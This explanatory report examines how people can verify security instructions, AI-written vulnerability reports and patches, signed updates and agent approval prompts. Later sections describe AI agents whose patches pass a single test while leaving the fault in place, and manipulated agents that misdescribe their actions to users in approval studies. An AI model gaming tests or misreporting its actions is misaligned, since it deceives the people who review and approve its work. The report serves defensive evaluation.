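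A hospital has far more to lose, but the more important differences are that it may need a day to test a patch and that its computers differ greatly in how easily an attacker can reach them. Larger stakes alone don't determine whether it should act or check, because if L and H both grow 2,000 times larger, the balance between them stays the same and only the cost of the check matters less.

Suppose a hospital has an L of $10 million and an H of $6 million. A patch has a 99 per cent chance of being genuine and sound. A day's testing costs $5,000 and misses 5 per cent of bad patches.

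| Hospital computer | Hourly rate of attack | Install at once | Test for a day first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable from the internet | 0.01 | $60,000 | $2.12 million |
| Isolated from the internet | 0.0001 | $60,000 | $32,000 |

The hospital should patch the first computer immediately but test the patch before installing it on the second. Using the same rule for every machine would be wrong for one of them.

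English hospitals have suffered from long delays in installing security patches. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that spread between computers and locked their files for ransom, disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. Ezra and Zhang, who write for an investment firm, note that Microsoft had released the patch against it 59 days earlier. The hospitals could have tested the patch for a month and still installed it in time. Seven years later, the CrowdStrike update harmed hospitals that had received it immediately.

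A power company may not be able to restart its control equipment until the next planned shutdown, so installing a patch at once could cause a power cut. For some old equipment, the manufacturer no longer makes patches. Ezra and Zhang describe attacks on supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer received patches and whose weaknesses had been public for months. In either case, the operator can still lower h by keeping the equipment off the internet and limiting who can connect to it. If a patch exists, this gives engineers time to test it properly, as long as no forgotten connection is still open.

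## What shows that an AI-written vulnerability report or patch is right?

Hospitals and power companies that test a patch before installing it rely on someone else's judgement that the fault is real and the repair sensible. For most programs, that judgement comes from the maintainers, the programmers who look after the code and decide which changes to accept. They know the code better than almost anyone who will install the patch, but because of AI they now receive more claims than they can comfortably check.

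### The reports sent to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars and televisions contain it, and Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads its development, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report genuine vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid out more than $90,000 for 81 of them, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

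By then, about a fifth of the year's reports were "AI slop", chatbot text that people had submitted without checking. Some of these reports had plausible titles, such as "Buffer overflow in strcpy", which names a real type of fault and a real function. Only about 5 per cent of all the year's reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities.

Each report took three or four of the seven people on curl's security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If one report in 20 was genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every vulnerability it confirmed, not counting the repair. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

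Stenberg tried several ways to discourage bad reports, according to an account of one of his talks by LWN, a free-software news site. He added a form that asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. When he banned people, they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

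### When the reports improved

Low-quality AI-written reports had largely disappeared by March 2026. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every report now showed signs of AI, but 15 to 16 per cent described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. More of the remaining reports described ordinary bugs than before.

The end of the payments may have put off people who were only guessing, but it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend. Good AI-assisted reports had also reached curl while it was still paying. In December 2025, according to one of Stenberg's weekly emails, people had used AI tools to find all three of the vulnerabilities that curl was waiting to announce. Two of the six reports that arrived that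 week were plainly slop. So knowing that someone had used AI did little to help the team judge whether a report was right.

Better reports meant more work, because a genuine fault needs a patch, a search for the versions it affects and a public notice. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. On May 14 alone, curl received 18 reports, as many as in two months two years earlier. Stenberg describes the strain on the team in *The pressure* (2026).

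The team took a break in July and accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. Since October 26, it has asked people to report less serious faults in public so that outsiders can help assess them. But a team that stops reading reports for a month misses genuine warnings along with false ones, and criminals can read public reports before the fix is released.

### Five kinds of evidence

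The table lists the evidence someone can give to support a fault report or a patch, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation | What the fault is supposed to be, and where | Whether any of it is true | Someone who knows the code |
| A repeatable demonstration | The program really does misbehave | How likely an attack is, and how to repair the fault | A programmer with an isolated machine |
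| A test that fails before the patch and passes after it | The patch changes the result in that case | Similar cases, and damage elsewhere | A programmer who can build the program |
| Wider testing | The patch holds up in many cases | Cases that nobody tried | A team with good tests and computing time |
| A machine-checked proof | The code has a stated property in every case the proof covers | Whether it is the right property | Anyone can run the checker, but judging the property takes a specialist |

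### Explanations

In May 2026, curl's team received an analysis of the project's 178,000 lines of code by Anthropic's Mythos model. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", but "confirmed" reflected only the model's confidence. After some hours of work, the team accepted one, of low severity (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). Three others concerned limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. The analysis was still useful because it also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms.

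Other AI-assisted searches of curl gave similar results. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. By June 12, the curl team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg estimates that other AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before the Mythos analysis. He thinks probably only a dozen or so of their findings, perhaps more, were confirmed vulnerabilities. These tools can often supply a patch too, though he says it usually isn't a complete fix.

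A good explanation shows an expert where to look. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* concerns a JavaScript package for cryptography. It lists the files and lines that cause the package to create secret keys from Math.random, a function that JavaScript programmers know they shouldn't use for secrets. A programmer can read those lines to check whether the description is correct. Claude and an outside security firm each rated the fault's severity as high, and the page's space for the maintainer's rating is blank.

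Explanations also persuade people who can't easily check them. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 Master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. All the patches compiled and passed the relevant tests. Besides correctness, people preferred patches that came with a clear explanation of how they removed the fault, kept the program working as before and looked easy to install. A clear explanation helps a reviewer find mistakes, but a wrong patch can also have a clear explanation.

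After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two patches and an AI the other. AI models had written both. Most participants ignored the claim, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and some openly admitted their bias. Those who switched because of the claim had learned nothing about whether either patch worked.

### Demonstrations

Programmers can check a reported fault without trusting the explanation if they can trigger it themselves. Security researchers call a demonstration of a fault a proof of concept. It might be a file that crashes a program every time someone opens it. The curl project asks people who report faults to include one, which its programmers can then turn into a permanent test.

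On September 15, 2026, an Anthropic researcher reported one of curl's worst faults in years, which she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner, presumably an AI tool. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl used memory it had already freed. In the right conditions, the server could then run its own code on the victim's computer. The report included a packaged system for reproducing the fault, and curl's team confirmed it within hours.

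The team nevertheless rated the fault high rather than critical. For the attack to work, the victim has to upload a file of roughly the right size to a malicious server, and the attacker has to know how the victim's copy of curl arranges its memory. A crash is much more likely. The demonstration showed that an attack was possible, but the team had to judge from other evidence how likely it was. curl's maintainers also receive demonstrations in which an AI has made curl misbehave by finding a strange combination of settings that hardly anybody would ever use.

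A demonstration is itself a program from a stranger, so a careful programmer runs it on an isolated machine. Most people who receive an urgent security instruction don't have one. If a web page offers them a command that supposedly checks whether their computer is infected, running it may infect the computer, as in the paste-and-run scams.

### One test, before and after

A maintainer can run the same demonstration after applying the patch. If the program crashed before and no longer does, the patch has changed something relevant. The first run matters as much as the second, because a test that would have passed without the patch is no evidence that the patch works.

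A patch can pass this test without repairing the fault. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler prepares a program, and another part runs it. When a command has 15 or more inputs, the compiler is supposed to pack them into a single list. In one kind of command, it used the wrong limit and left 15 inputs unpacked. The part that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and crashed.

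mruby's developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, to make sure that the value was a list before using it. The reported crash stopped, but a similar command still read memory it shouldn't have. If the first input happened to be a list, the new check let it through, and mruby took that one input for all 15 and went on to calculate a wrong answer. The user would no longer see a crash, so the error had become harder to notice.

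Errors like the mruby patch are not rare. OpenAI's Codex, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 per cent of the 300 tasks in an earlier set of known vulnerabilities, where a patch only had to stop one demonstration of the fault. Shen and colleagues compared its patches with the crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed. In 92 tasks, the developers had repaired the fault outside the listed functions. In 64 per cent of those, Codex changed a function on the list and still passed. Some of these patches may have been sound, since programmers can often repair a fault in more than one place, but the test could not distinguish them from patches like the one for mruby.

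### How many patches pass and are still wrong?

Shen and colleagues then built a harder set of 213 tasks from 32 projects and gave it to 11 AI agents. They tested each patch with the original demonstration and with other inputs that had crashed the unpatched program. They had found these inputs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically varied inputs. They also ran the project's tests and checked whether the patched program produced the same results on harmless inputs as a correctly patched copy.

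| What the patch had to pass | Share passed by the top three agents |
|---|---|
| The original demonstration | Over 97% |
| Several demonstrations | 75–82% |
| Several demonstrations and checks of normal behaviour | About half |

Across all 11 agents, the success rate measured with the single demonstration was 1.83 times the rate measured with the full set of checks. At that ratio, about 45 of every 100 patches that passed the demonstration would fail the full set. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent, and larger budgets did not help.

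This does not mean that half of all AI-written patches are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose faults whose proper repair lay outside the crash trace, where agents are most likely to write a superficial patch. They also moved old faults into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code, because agents can reproduce published repairs from memory. In the earlier set of tasks, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. A memorized patch may correctly repair the old fault, but it is poor evidence that the agent can repair a new one.

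DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test how well AI systems could find and repair faults without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, also tested two simpler agents for comparison. Reviewers read the patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38 per cent) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46 per cent) were wrong. One patch stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The program works out each pixel's colour partly from neighbouring pixels, which the patch mishandled, and no test covered this.

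The competing teams' systems mostly did better. Team Atlanta got 83.8 per cent of its patches right, Trail of Bits 79.2 per cent and Shellphish 100 per cent. Shellphish's system fuzzed the program for five minutes after each patch and filtered the results strictly, though it may also have patched easier faults. Strict filtering is like moving the cut-off in signal detection theory. A system that submits only its safest patches will make few mistakes but may leave more faults unrepaired.

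An AI can also write the extra tests. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes a system that turned descriptions of bugs into tests and used them to judge patches by another AI agent. Of 245 wrong patches, the tests caught 105. For 53 of the 140 they missed, the test checked only whether an error still occurred, so any patch that removed the error could pass, whatever else it did. These were general software bugs rather than security faults.

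In the earlier model of checking, m was the share of false instructions that pass a check, set at 5 per cent in the invented example. Here the equivalent figure, the share of wrong patches that passed the tests, was 57 per cent. If half of an agent's patches are right and the tests never reject a right one, a patch that passes has about a 64 per cent chance of being right, up from 50 per cent before testing. Someone told only that the patch passed its tests can't tell whether the tests were this weak or much stronger.

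Patches written by people also fail. Shen and colleagues examined the official patches for their tasks, found that some had never removed the underlying fault, and discarded those tasks. A genuine update can also do harm, as CrowdStrike's did, so a maintainer has reason to ask for the same evidence whoever wrote the code.

### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every possible case, while tests cover only the cases somebody tries. A programmer first states a property in a precise language, for instance that a program never reads outside the memory assigned to it. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a program called a proof checker checks each step. It rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the earlier ones, regardless of who wrote it or how convincing the explanation sounds.

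George Necula (1997) applied this idea to software from strangers in *Proof-Carrying Code*. In his scheme, the supplier does the hard part, which is to find the proof, and the recipient only has to check it. It works in four steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, a set of rules about what a program may do.
2. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rules.
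3. The recipient's computer examines the program and works out which statements would have to be true for it to obey them.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes those statements, and only then does the program run.

Suppose a program adds up a list of 100 numbers, in positions 0 to 99, and the policy forbids it to read anything else. The recipient's computer works out that i must be between 0 and 99 whenever the program reads position i. The short proof is that the program starts with i = 0, adds 1 each time, and reads only while i is less than 100.

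Suppose a criminal changes the program so that it reads while i is less than or equal to 100. The recipient's computer works out the required statements from the altered program. One of them is now false, because i can reach 100, so the old proof fails and nobody can write a valid new one. The recipient has caught the change without knowing who sent the program or consulting anyone else. A change that kept to the rules might have passed, but the program still could not have read anything outside the list.

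Such a proof protects the recipient only against what the policy forbids. A program could read only permitted memory and still send the passwords it finds there to a stranger, unless the policy rules that out. A policy requiring a patch to "remove the fault and change nothing else" is much harder to write, because somebody has to state precisely what the program should do in every situation. The recipient also relies on the checker and on the software that works out the statements to be proved. Necula's scheme keeps the checker small partly so that experts can inspect it thoroughly.

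The words "formally verified" on a product are not enough to show that its code is right. In 2026, Kobeissi announced two vulnerabilities in libcrux, a cryptography library that its maker, Cryspen, had presented as formally verified. A buyer would need to know which parts of the code the proofs covered and which properties they established. A shop owner could run a proof checker with one click if somebody had built it into the system, but could not judge whether its policy was good. Ordinary patches rarely come with such proofs.

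### An answer that is hard to find and easy to check

Some claims are so easy to test that nobody needs to know how an AI arrived at them. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages and prove their identity. Much of the web now depends on these curves. Part of each curve came from a seed, a starting number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found one that produced a curve with a secret weakness.

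The best available account came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who remembered making the seeds from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but had forgotten the exact words. In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the exact words, and nobody found them for three years.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced in October that a Claude model had solved the problem. Solinas's memory had been wrong. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which somebody had started with the computer's clock time.

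In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) checked this by writing his own version of the program. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, he started the generator with 871696354, the number of seconds from the beginning of 1970 to 01:52:34 on August 16, 1997 (Universal Time). He then took its output 20 bytes at a time, and the 1,842nd result was the seed NIST had published.

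A coincidence is practically impossible. Trying every second in two years as a starting time, about 63 million in all, and taking the first 10,000 results from each would give about 630 billion candidates. But 20 bytes can take about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ values, so the chance that a seed from some other source would be among those candidates is less than 1 in 10³⁶. Valsorda found matches for ten published seeds, from only six starting times.

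Any programmer can repeat this check with a short program and would spot a wrong answer at once, because the number would be different. Few security claims can be checked this way, because a patch has no published answer to compare it with.

Part of the method is still unexplained. In Valsorda's results, 21 seeds met all the known requirements, but only 10 of them appear in the standards. He looked for a rule that would account for the other 11 and found none.

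The match also shows only where the seeds came from, not whether the curves are safe. Valsorda argues separately that the NSA could not have used the most specific method cryptographers had proposed for hiding a weakness. That method required a choice among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable results, it would have had only about 2³⁰ to choose from, a trillion times fewer. A programmer can confirm the seeds in an afternoon, but it takes a cryptographer to judge whether another method could work with only 2³⁰ choices.

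## How can a recipient confirm who sent an instruction and what it will do?

Few recipients can examine a patch the way its maintainers do. Confirming who sent an instruction can be much easier, because a recipient who doubts a message can contact the supposed sender another way.

### Leaving the message

Someone who sees a pop-up about a Windows update can close it and open Windows Update from the Settings menu. Someone who gets a call claiming to be from their bank can hang up and ring the number printed on their card. Neither has to judge how convincing the message was. A criminal can choose what a pop-up or caller says, but can't change the number already printed on a bank card.

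Contacting the sender to check an instruction works only if the contact details come from somewhere other than the sender. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues invented a government agency and contacted 644 older people around Chicago, whose average age was 86, about unusual activity on their retirement benefits. Of the 186 people who answered a call, 94 raised no doubts or gave the caller information. Another 17 rang the number in the agency's letter or email, and 12 of them also raised no doubts or gave information.

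The 17 people who rang may already have believed the letter, and with so few people the difference could be due to chance. But ringing clearly gave them little protection, since the researchers answered the calls. Searching the web can fail in the same way, because criminals have bought advertisements that appear above the real results for ChatGPT and Claude. Using a program's own menu or an address the person already knows is safer.

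Which?'s *Deepfake phone calls* advises people checking a call to ring back from a different line or wait at least 10 to 15 minutes first, because a scammer can keep the line open after the victim hangs up. In Britain, customers of many banks can also dial 159, a shared number, and choose their bank from an automated menu. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommends 159, the number on the card, and the bank's own website or app (*What to do about a scam call, text or message*).

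A person who hangs up on a genuine employee loses only a few minutes, because they can call back and finish the conversation. Judging a message by its appearance is riskier, because someone who mistakes a real warning for a fake may never look at it again.

### Apps that show whether the bank is calling

Some banks let customers check during a call whether it is really from the bank. Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool* describes a tool from the British building society Nationwide. A customer opens the app during the call and sees either the name of the employee on the line or a message that Nationwide is not calling. Monzo, a mainly app-based British bank, has a similar screen. A scammer might claim that the screen is broken, so Monzo tells customers to hang up on anyone who says this.

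These screens help confirm which organisation is calling. Caller ID does not, even when the phone network has signed it to prevent forgery, because the signature covers only the phone number and who may use it (*BVI*, 2026).

A worried customer may not think to open the bank's app. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced an automatic check for Android phones. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone uses the bank's app to check whether the bank is really calling, and ends the call if it is not. Google started with Revolut, Itaú and Nubank. The customer must have installed the bank's app and signed in, and the check covers only calls that appear to come from participating banks, so it would not stop a stranger who claims to be from Microsoft.

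Banks and their partners have published figures on these services, but the figures mostly measure use:

- Monzo customers have reported more than 18,000 attempted frauds that they identified with the call screen since 2023, according to Which?
- CommBank, an Australian bank, says customers used its call-checking tool 3.8 million times in the year to June 2024. Their scam losses halved that year, but the bank had introduced several other measures (*CBA cuts scam losses for customers*, 2024).
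- More than 400,000 calls went through 159 in a year, according to Stop Scams UK's *What your membership delivered in 2025-26* (2026). The organisation's figure of £4.5 million in savings assumes that 1 per cent of the calls each prevented a loss of £1,000.

None of these figures compares people who checked with similar people who did not. Talking to somebody else may also help. In *Exposed to Scams* (2019), 51 per cent of people who reported that a cashier, bank teller or other third party had stepped in avoided losing money. This is encouraging because many of them were presumably about to pay, but the figure doesn't show how many would have stopped anyway.

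### Hash, sign, verify

Computers can check where a file came from without a phone call. A digital signature does this in three steps:

1. The publisher's computer calculates a hash of the file, a short number that serves as its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is always 256 bits long, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash.
2. The publisher combines the hash with a private key, a secret number, to produce the signature.
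3. The recipient's computer calculates the hash of the file it received. It then uses the publisher's public key, which anyone may know, to test whether the signature fits that hash.

A example with small numbers shows how RSA, one of the older signature methods, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The publisher calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If a criminal has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the remainder of 4 no longer matches the hash.

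Anyone could work out this private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are impractical to split. Real systems also add safeguards that this example leaves out.

The recipient needs the right public key, and a criminal who supplies both the file and the key can make them match. A hash printed beside a download button has the same problem, because whoever controls the page can replace both the file and the hash. A built-in updater avoids this because its public key arrived earlier, with the program or the operating system. This is the technical reason to prefer the system's own update screen to a download page.

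Verification then confirms that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. The signature doesn't cover other files that come with it, as the Canon program in the ChatGPT scam showed. It also doesn't show whether the file is the latest version, whether a thief has the key, or whether the program is safe.

### Old updates and stolen keys

An old update's signature can remain valid after the update's faults become public. A criminal who controls a download server could supply that update, or keep offering the version a computer already has so that its owner never learns of a new one. In the second case, the owner fails to act on a genuine security instruction because the criminal has hidden it.

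The Update Framework (TUF), a design for update systems, addresses both problems. According to TUF's *Security*, the recipient's computer should never accept files older than those it has already seen, and trust should expire unless somebody renews it. The publisher therefore signs a list of current versions that includes an expiry date. If the list lasts one day, a criminal can hide a new update for about a day before the computer detects a problem. The computer may still be unable to get the update, but its owner can then look for another way to get it.

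The signed list covers the whole collection of files, so a criminal can't combine versions that the publisher never released together. TUF also specifies each file's size, so a malicious server can't fill the disk with an endless download.

A publisher using TUF gives different keys different jobs to limit the damage from stolen keys. Keys on internet-connected servers, which are easier to steal, get little authority. The publisher can require signatures from several keys for important decisions.

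Suppose any three of five keys are enough, and a criminal has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each one. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when a single key is enough. Keeping all five keys on the same office computer would remove almost all of this benefit.

Not every project needs the whole design. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the signing-tools project Sigstore, splits it into three mostly independent parts: protecting keys, dividing authority between them, and detecting withheld updates.

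### Public logs

Even with these protections, someone who has enough keys could sign a special version of a program and send it to one victim, and the publisher might never find out. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public list that the operator can add to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. If computers accept only updates that appear in the log, the attacker has to publish the false update where the publisher can see it.

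A log may have millions of entries, so a phone can't download the whole log to check one update. The operator therefore hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing and hashing until only one hash, called the root, remains. A change to any entry would change the root.

To prove that an entry is in a log of eight, the operator supplies three hashes, one each for the neighbouring entry, the neighbouring pair and the other group of four. The phone combines them with the hash of its own update and checks that the result equals the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a proof for one entry among a million (roughly 2²⁰) takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

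The operator could still cheat by showing different lists to different people, so phones and independent observers need to compare roots. Somebody also has to read the entries to catch any that shouldn't be there. Google announced a log of this kind for its Android apps in May 2026, and says it did not intend to release any Google-signed app that is missing from the log. Anyone can inspect the log, but Google is best placed to notice an entry it did not make.

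### Comparing independent builds

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into the program that users install. This step is called a build. If criminals control the build computer, they can add malicious code that appears nowhere in the source code, and the company will then sign the resulting program.

Outsiders can detect this with reproducible builds, in which several independent parties build the program from the same source code and compare the hashes of the results. If all the hashes match, any tampering with the build must have been done in the same way to every party's copy. Programmers first have to remove harmless differences, such as the date that many build tools write into a program, because even one changed character gives a different hash.

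Comparing hashes takes no skill, so an update system could accept only programs that at least, say, three parties had reproduced. But the parties need access to the source code, which many companies keep secret. Their agreement also shows only that the program matches the source, so if the source contains malware, they will all reproduce it.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Two well-known attacks show that a program can come from its real vendor and still be malicious. The first was on SolarWinds, which sells Orion, software that organisations use to manage their computer networks. Intruders got into the company's build system and installed a program that detected when an Orion build began and briefly replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor. SolarWinds signed the finished updates and released them from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, and nobody outside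 the company raised the alarm until December. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

A customer who distrusted the update notice could have called SolarWinds on a known number. The staff would have truthfully confirmed that the company had released the update.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, which Andres Freund noticed after about five weeks, came from a maintainer using the name Jia Tan. The maintainer had contributed useful work to the project for more than two years and gained the authority to publish releases. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source repository, where other programmers were more likely to look.

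Freund found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on his computer took about half a second longer than usual, not through any formal check. By then, the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux systems.

| Check | What it confirms | SolarWinds update | XZ Utils release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Somebody with the key signed this file | Passed | Passed |
| The Update Framework | The update is current and enough keys signed it | Would have passed | Would have passed, unless a second maintainer had to sign and refused |
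| Transparency log | The publisher's release is public | Would have passed | Would have passed |
| Independent builds | The program matches the source code | Would have failed, if the builders had the clean source | Would have passed, if everyone built from the release package |

Anyone who independently built XZ from its public source repository instead of the release package would have got a different result. They might have traced the difference to the extra script, although release packages at the time often contained extra files for innocent reasons. Orion was not open source, but SolarWinds could have built it a second time on a separate system and compared the two builds.

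### Displays that the agent cannot write

When an AI agent installs software, the approval prompt shown to the user may not accurately describe what the agent is about to do, even if the package comes from the right publisher. If an attacker has manipulated the agent, any description it writes could be false.

European payment rules already address a similar problem. As Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a customer who authorises a remote payment must see the amount and the payee, and the authorisation code must work only for that amount and payee. A thief who obtains the code for a £20 payment to a florist can't use it to send £2,000 to someone else.

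Kodathala and colleagues applied the same idea to agents in October 2026. In their design, a separate computer called a gateway stands between the agent and anything it could damage:

1. The agent asks the gateway to carry out an operation, such as sending an email.
2. The gateway writes the operation in a fixed format, stores it and calculates its hash.
3. The user's phone shows a card that the gateway has built from the stored operation.
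4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message tied to that hash, using a private key that the agent cannot reach.
5. The gateway verifies the signature and carries out the stored operation once.

The hashing, signing and verifying steps are the same here, except that the user signs. If the agent later requests a different recipient, the hash changes and the gateway rejects the request, so approval for one email can't authorize a different one.

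The card lists every recipient, account, web address and file that the operation affects. The agent may add an explanation, which appears in a separate box marked as untrusted. In one example, the user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent's description mentions only the boss, but the card's title includes a second recipient.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, September 2026) proposes something similar for agents that use web browsers. Just before the agent submits a form, the browser reads the form's actual destination, recipient and amount and displays them in its own frame, which the web page cannot alter. It also warns about any recipient or amount the user never mentioned. The most prominent button is "Deny". If the user approves, the browser checks the outgoing request and blocks it if the recipient or amount has changed since approval.

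Many existing agent tools let someone change an operation after the user has approved it. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this for eight approval mechanisms, and four allowed it.

### Results without human subjects

Irshad and colleagues tested their card in 293 trials with several AI models and invented web pages, some harmless and some malicious.

| What the approver saw | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
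|---|---|---|
| No request for approval | 78% | 80% |
| A summary based on the page's own label | 72% | 77% |
| The card | 0% | 78% |

The approver was a simple rule, not a person, and it denied every action that the card marked as high risk. The zero therefore shows that the browser flagged or stopped the attacks in this test, but not how many people would heed the flag. Some models also had very few trials, in one case only seven.

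The October proposal also used simulated approvers instead of human subjects. In one test, Kodathala and colleagues ran 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack, with an agent that lied about what it was doing. When the agent wrote the card, 54 per cent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 3 per cent when the gateway wrote it. That 3 per cent were all actions that the gateway's rules allowed without asking for approval.

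That result assumes an approver who compares the whole card with the task every time, which the researchers say is better than any person would do. They also simulated an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. The gateway's card made no difference to this approver, and 54 per cent of the attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5 per cent. If people behave even partly like this, labelling the agent's text as untrusted may be much less effective than leaving it out.

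Kodathala and colleagues then used 15 AI models as approvers. The models refused 30 per cent of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98 per cent when they saw the card. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests with the card and none without it. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test, where the card showed placeholder text instead of a real message.

These results show that the card gives a careful reader enough information to catch most of the attacks. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, so people may not read the card carefully either. Although the October design limits how many requests an agent can make, attacks that relied on repeated requests still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time against a simulated approver who read only the card's main fields and sometimes missed a difference.

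A mathematical analysis leaves the same gap. The researchers used a program that analyses security protocols to prove that the gateway carries out only what the user approved. The proof assumes that the user decides from the card, not from the agent's explanation, and that only the owner can register the phone. It also assumes that the page shows the card accurately, because the phone signs the hash without displaying what it stands for.

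Researchers could study how people respond to approval cards by borrowing the design of *Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms* (2015). Its participants used an invented bank's app on their own phones for a week, and some had a version with a personalised mark that a fake app would lack. The simulated attack came on the seventh day, after participants had got used to logging in. The new experiment could similarly wait to simulate an attack until people had approved a few dozen harmless cards.

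Even a card that people read may not show enough about what a command such as "python3 setup.py" will do. A permission for that command should include the hash of setup.py, so that nobody can use the approval to run a different version of the file. The user would still need some other reason to believe the file is safe.

### An urgent library update

Suppose an agent tells a programmer that a library her online shop uses to read image files has a critical fault and that she must update it immediately. The shop has version 4.2.1, and the agent asks for permission to install version 4.2.3, which somebody published that morning.

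She leaves the prompt unanswered and opens the library's official project page from an address she saved months ago. She doesn't use the agent's link or ask the agent to confirm the warning, because if a false document misled it once, it could be misled again. According to an advisory in the project's security notices, the fault affects versions up to 4.2.1, and version 4.2.2, released three days earlier, fixes it.

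The threat is therefore real, as far as the maintainers can tell. According to the advisory, attackers have also started to use the fault, and a public catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities confirms this. Without these reports, the deadline would have remained uncertain, because catalogues can lag behind attackers.

Next she compares the details with the advisory. The library's name matches letter for letter, and her version is in the affected range, but the agent has proposed version 4.2.3 instead of the advisory's 4.2.2. This doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since 4.2.3 probably contains the same fix. But 4.2.2 has been public for three days, so security companies have had time to scan it, and the maintainers have named it as the fix. She tells the agent to install 4.2.2.

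The agent's package manager, a tool that fetches and installs libraries, downloads the file from the usual public collection and verifies its signature and hash. The signature shows that the file is the one the collection holds under that name, but depending on the system, it may not show that an honest maintainer uploaded it. The criminals who published the malicious versions of Axios had a valid access token, so a collection that signs every upload would have signed theirs too.

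If her agent has a trusted approval display, the display should show the library's name, version, source and file hash. Her permission covers that installation but no other package or later command, even if the agent claims the update requires one.

Before approving, she saves the shop's current code and the record of its library versions, and backs up the database to a place the agent can't reach. She installs the update on a test copy without customer data or passwords, places a trial order, and then updates the real shop. If the new version breaks something, she can restore the old one. That would bring back the fault, so she would also have to switch off image uploads until she found another fix.

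| Step | Which claim it helps settle | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Find the advisory independently | The threat exists; the deadline is real, if the advisory or a catalogue reports attacks | The maintainers and the people who run the catalogue |
| Match the name and the fixed version | The action is the one the maintainers recommend for this threat | The maintainers' judgement that the patch works |
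| Install through the signed channel | The sender is genuine and the file is unaltered | Everyone who holds the keys or can publish a release |
| Approve that operation alone | The agent does nothing beyond the installation | The maker of the approval display |
| Test it and keep a way back | The action does no obvious damage | The maintainers, for anything the test does not reveal |

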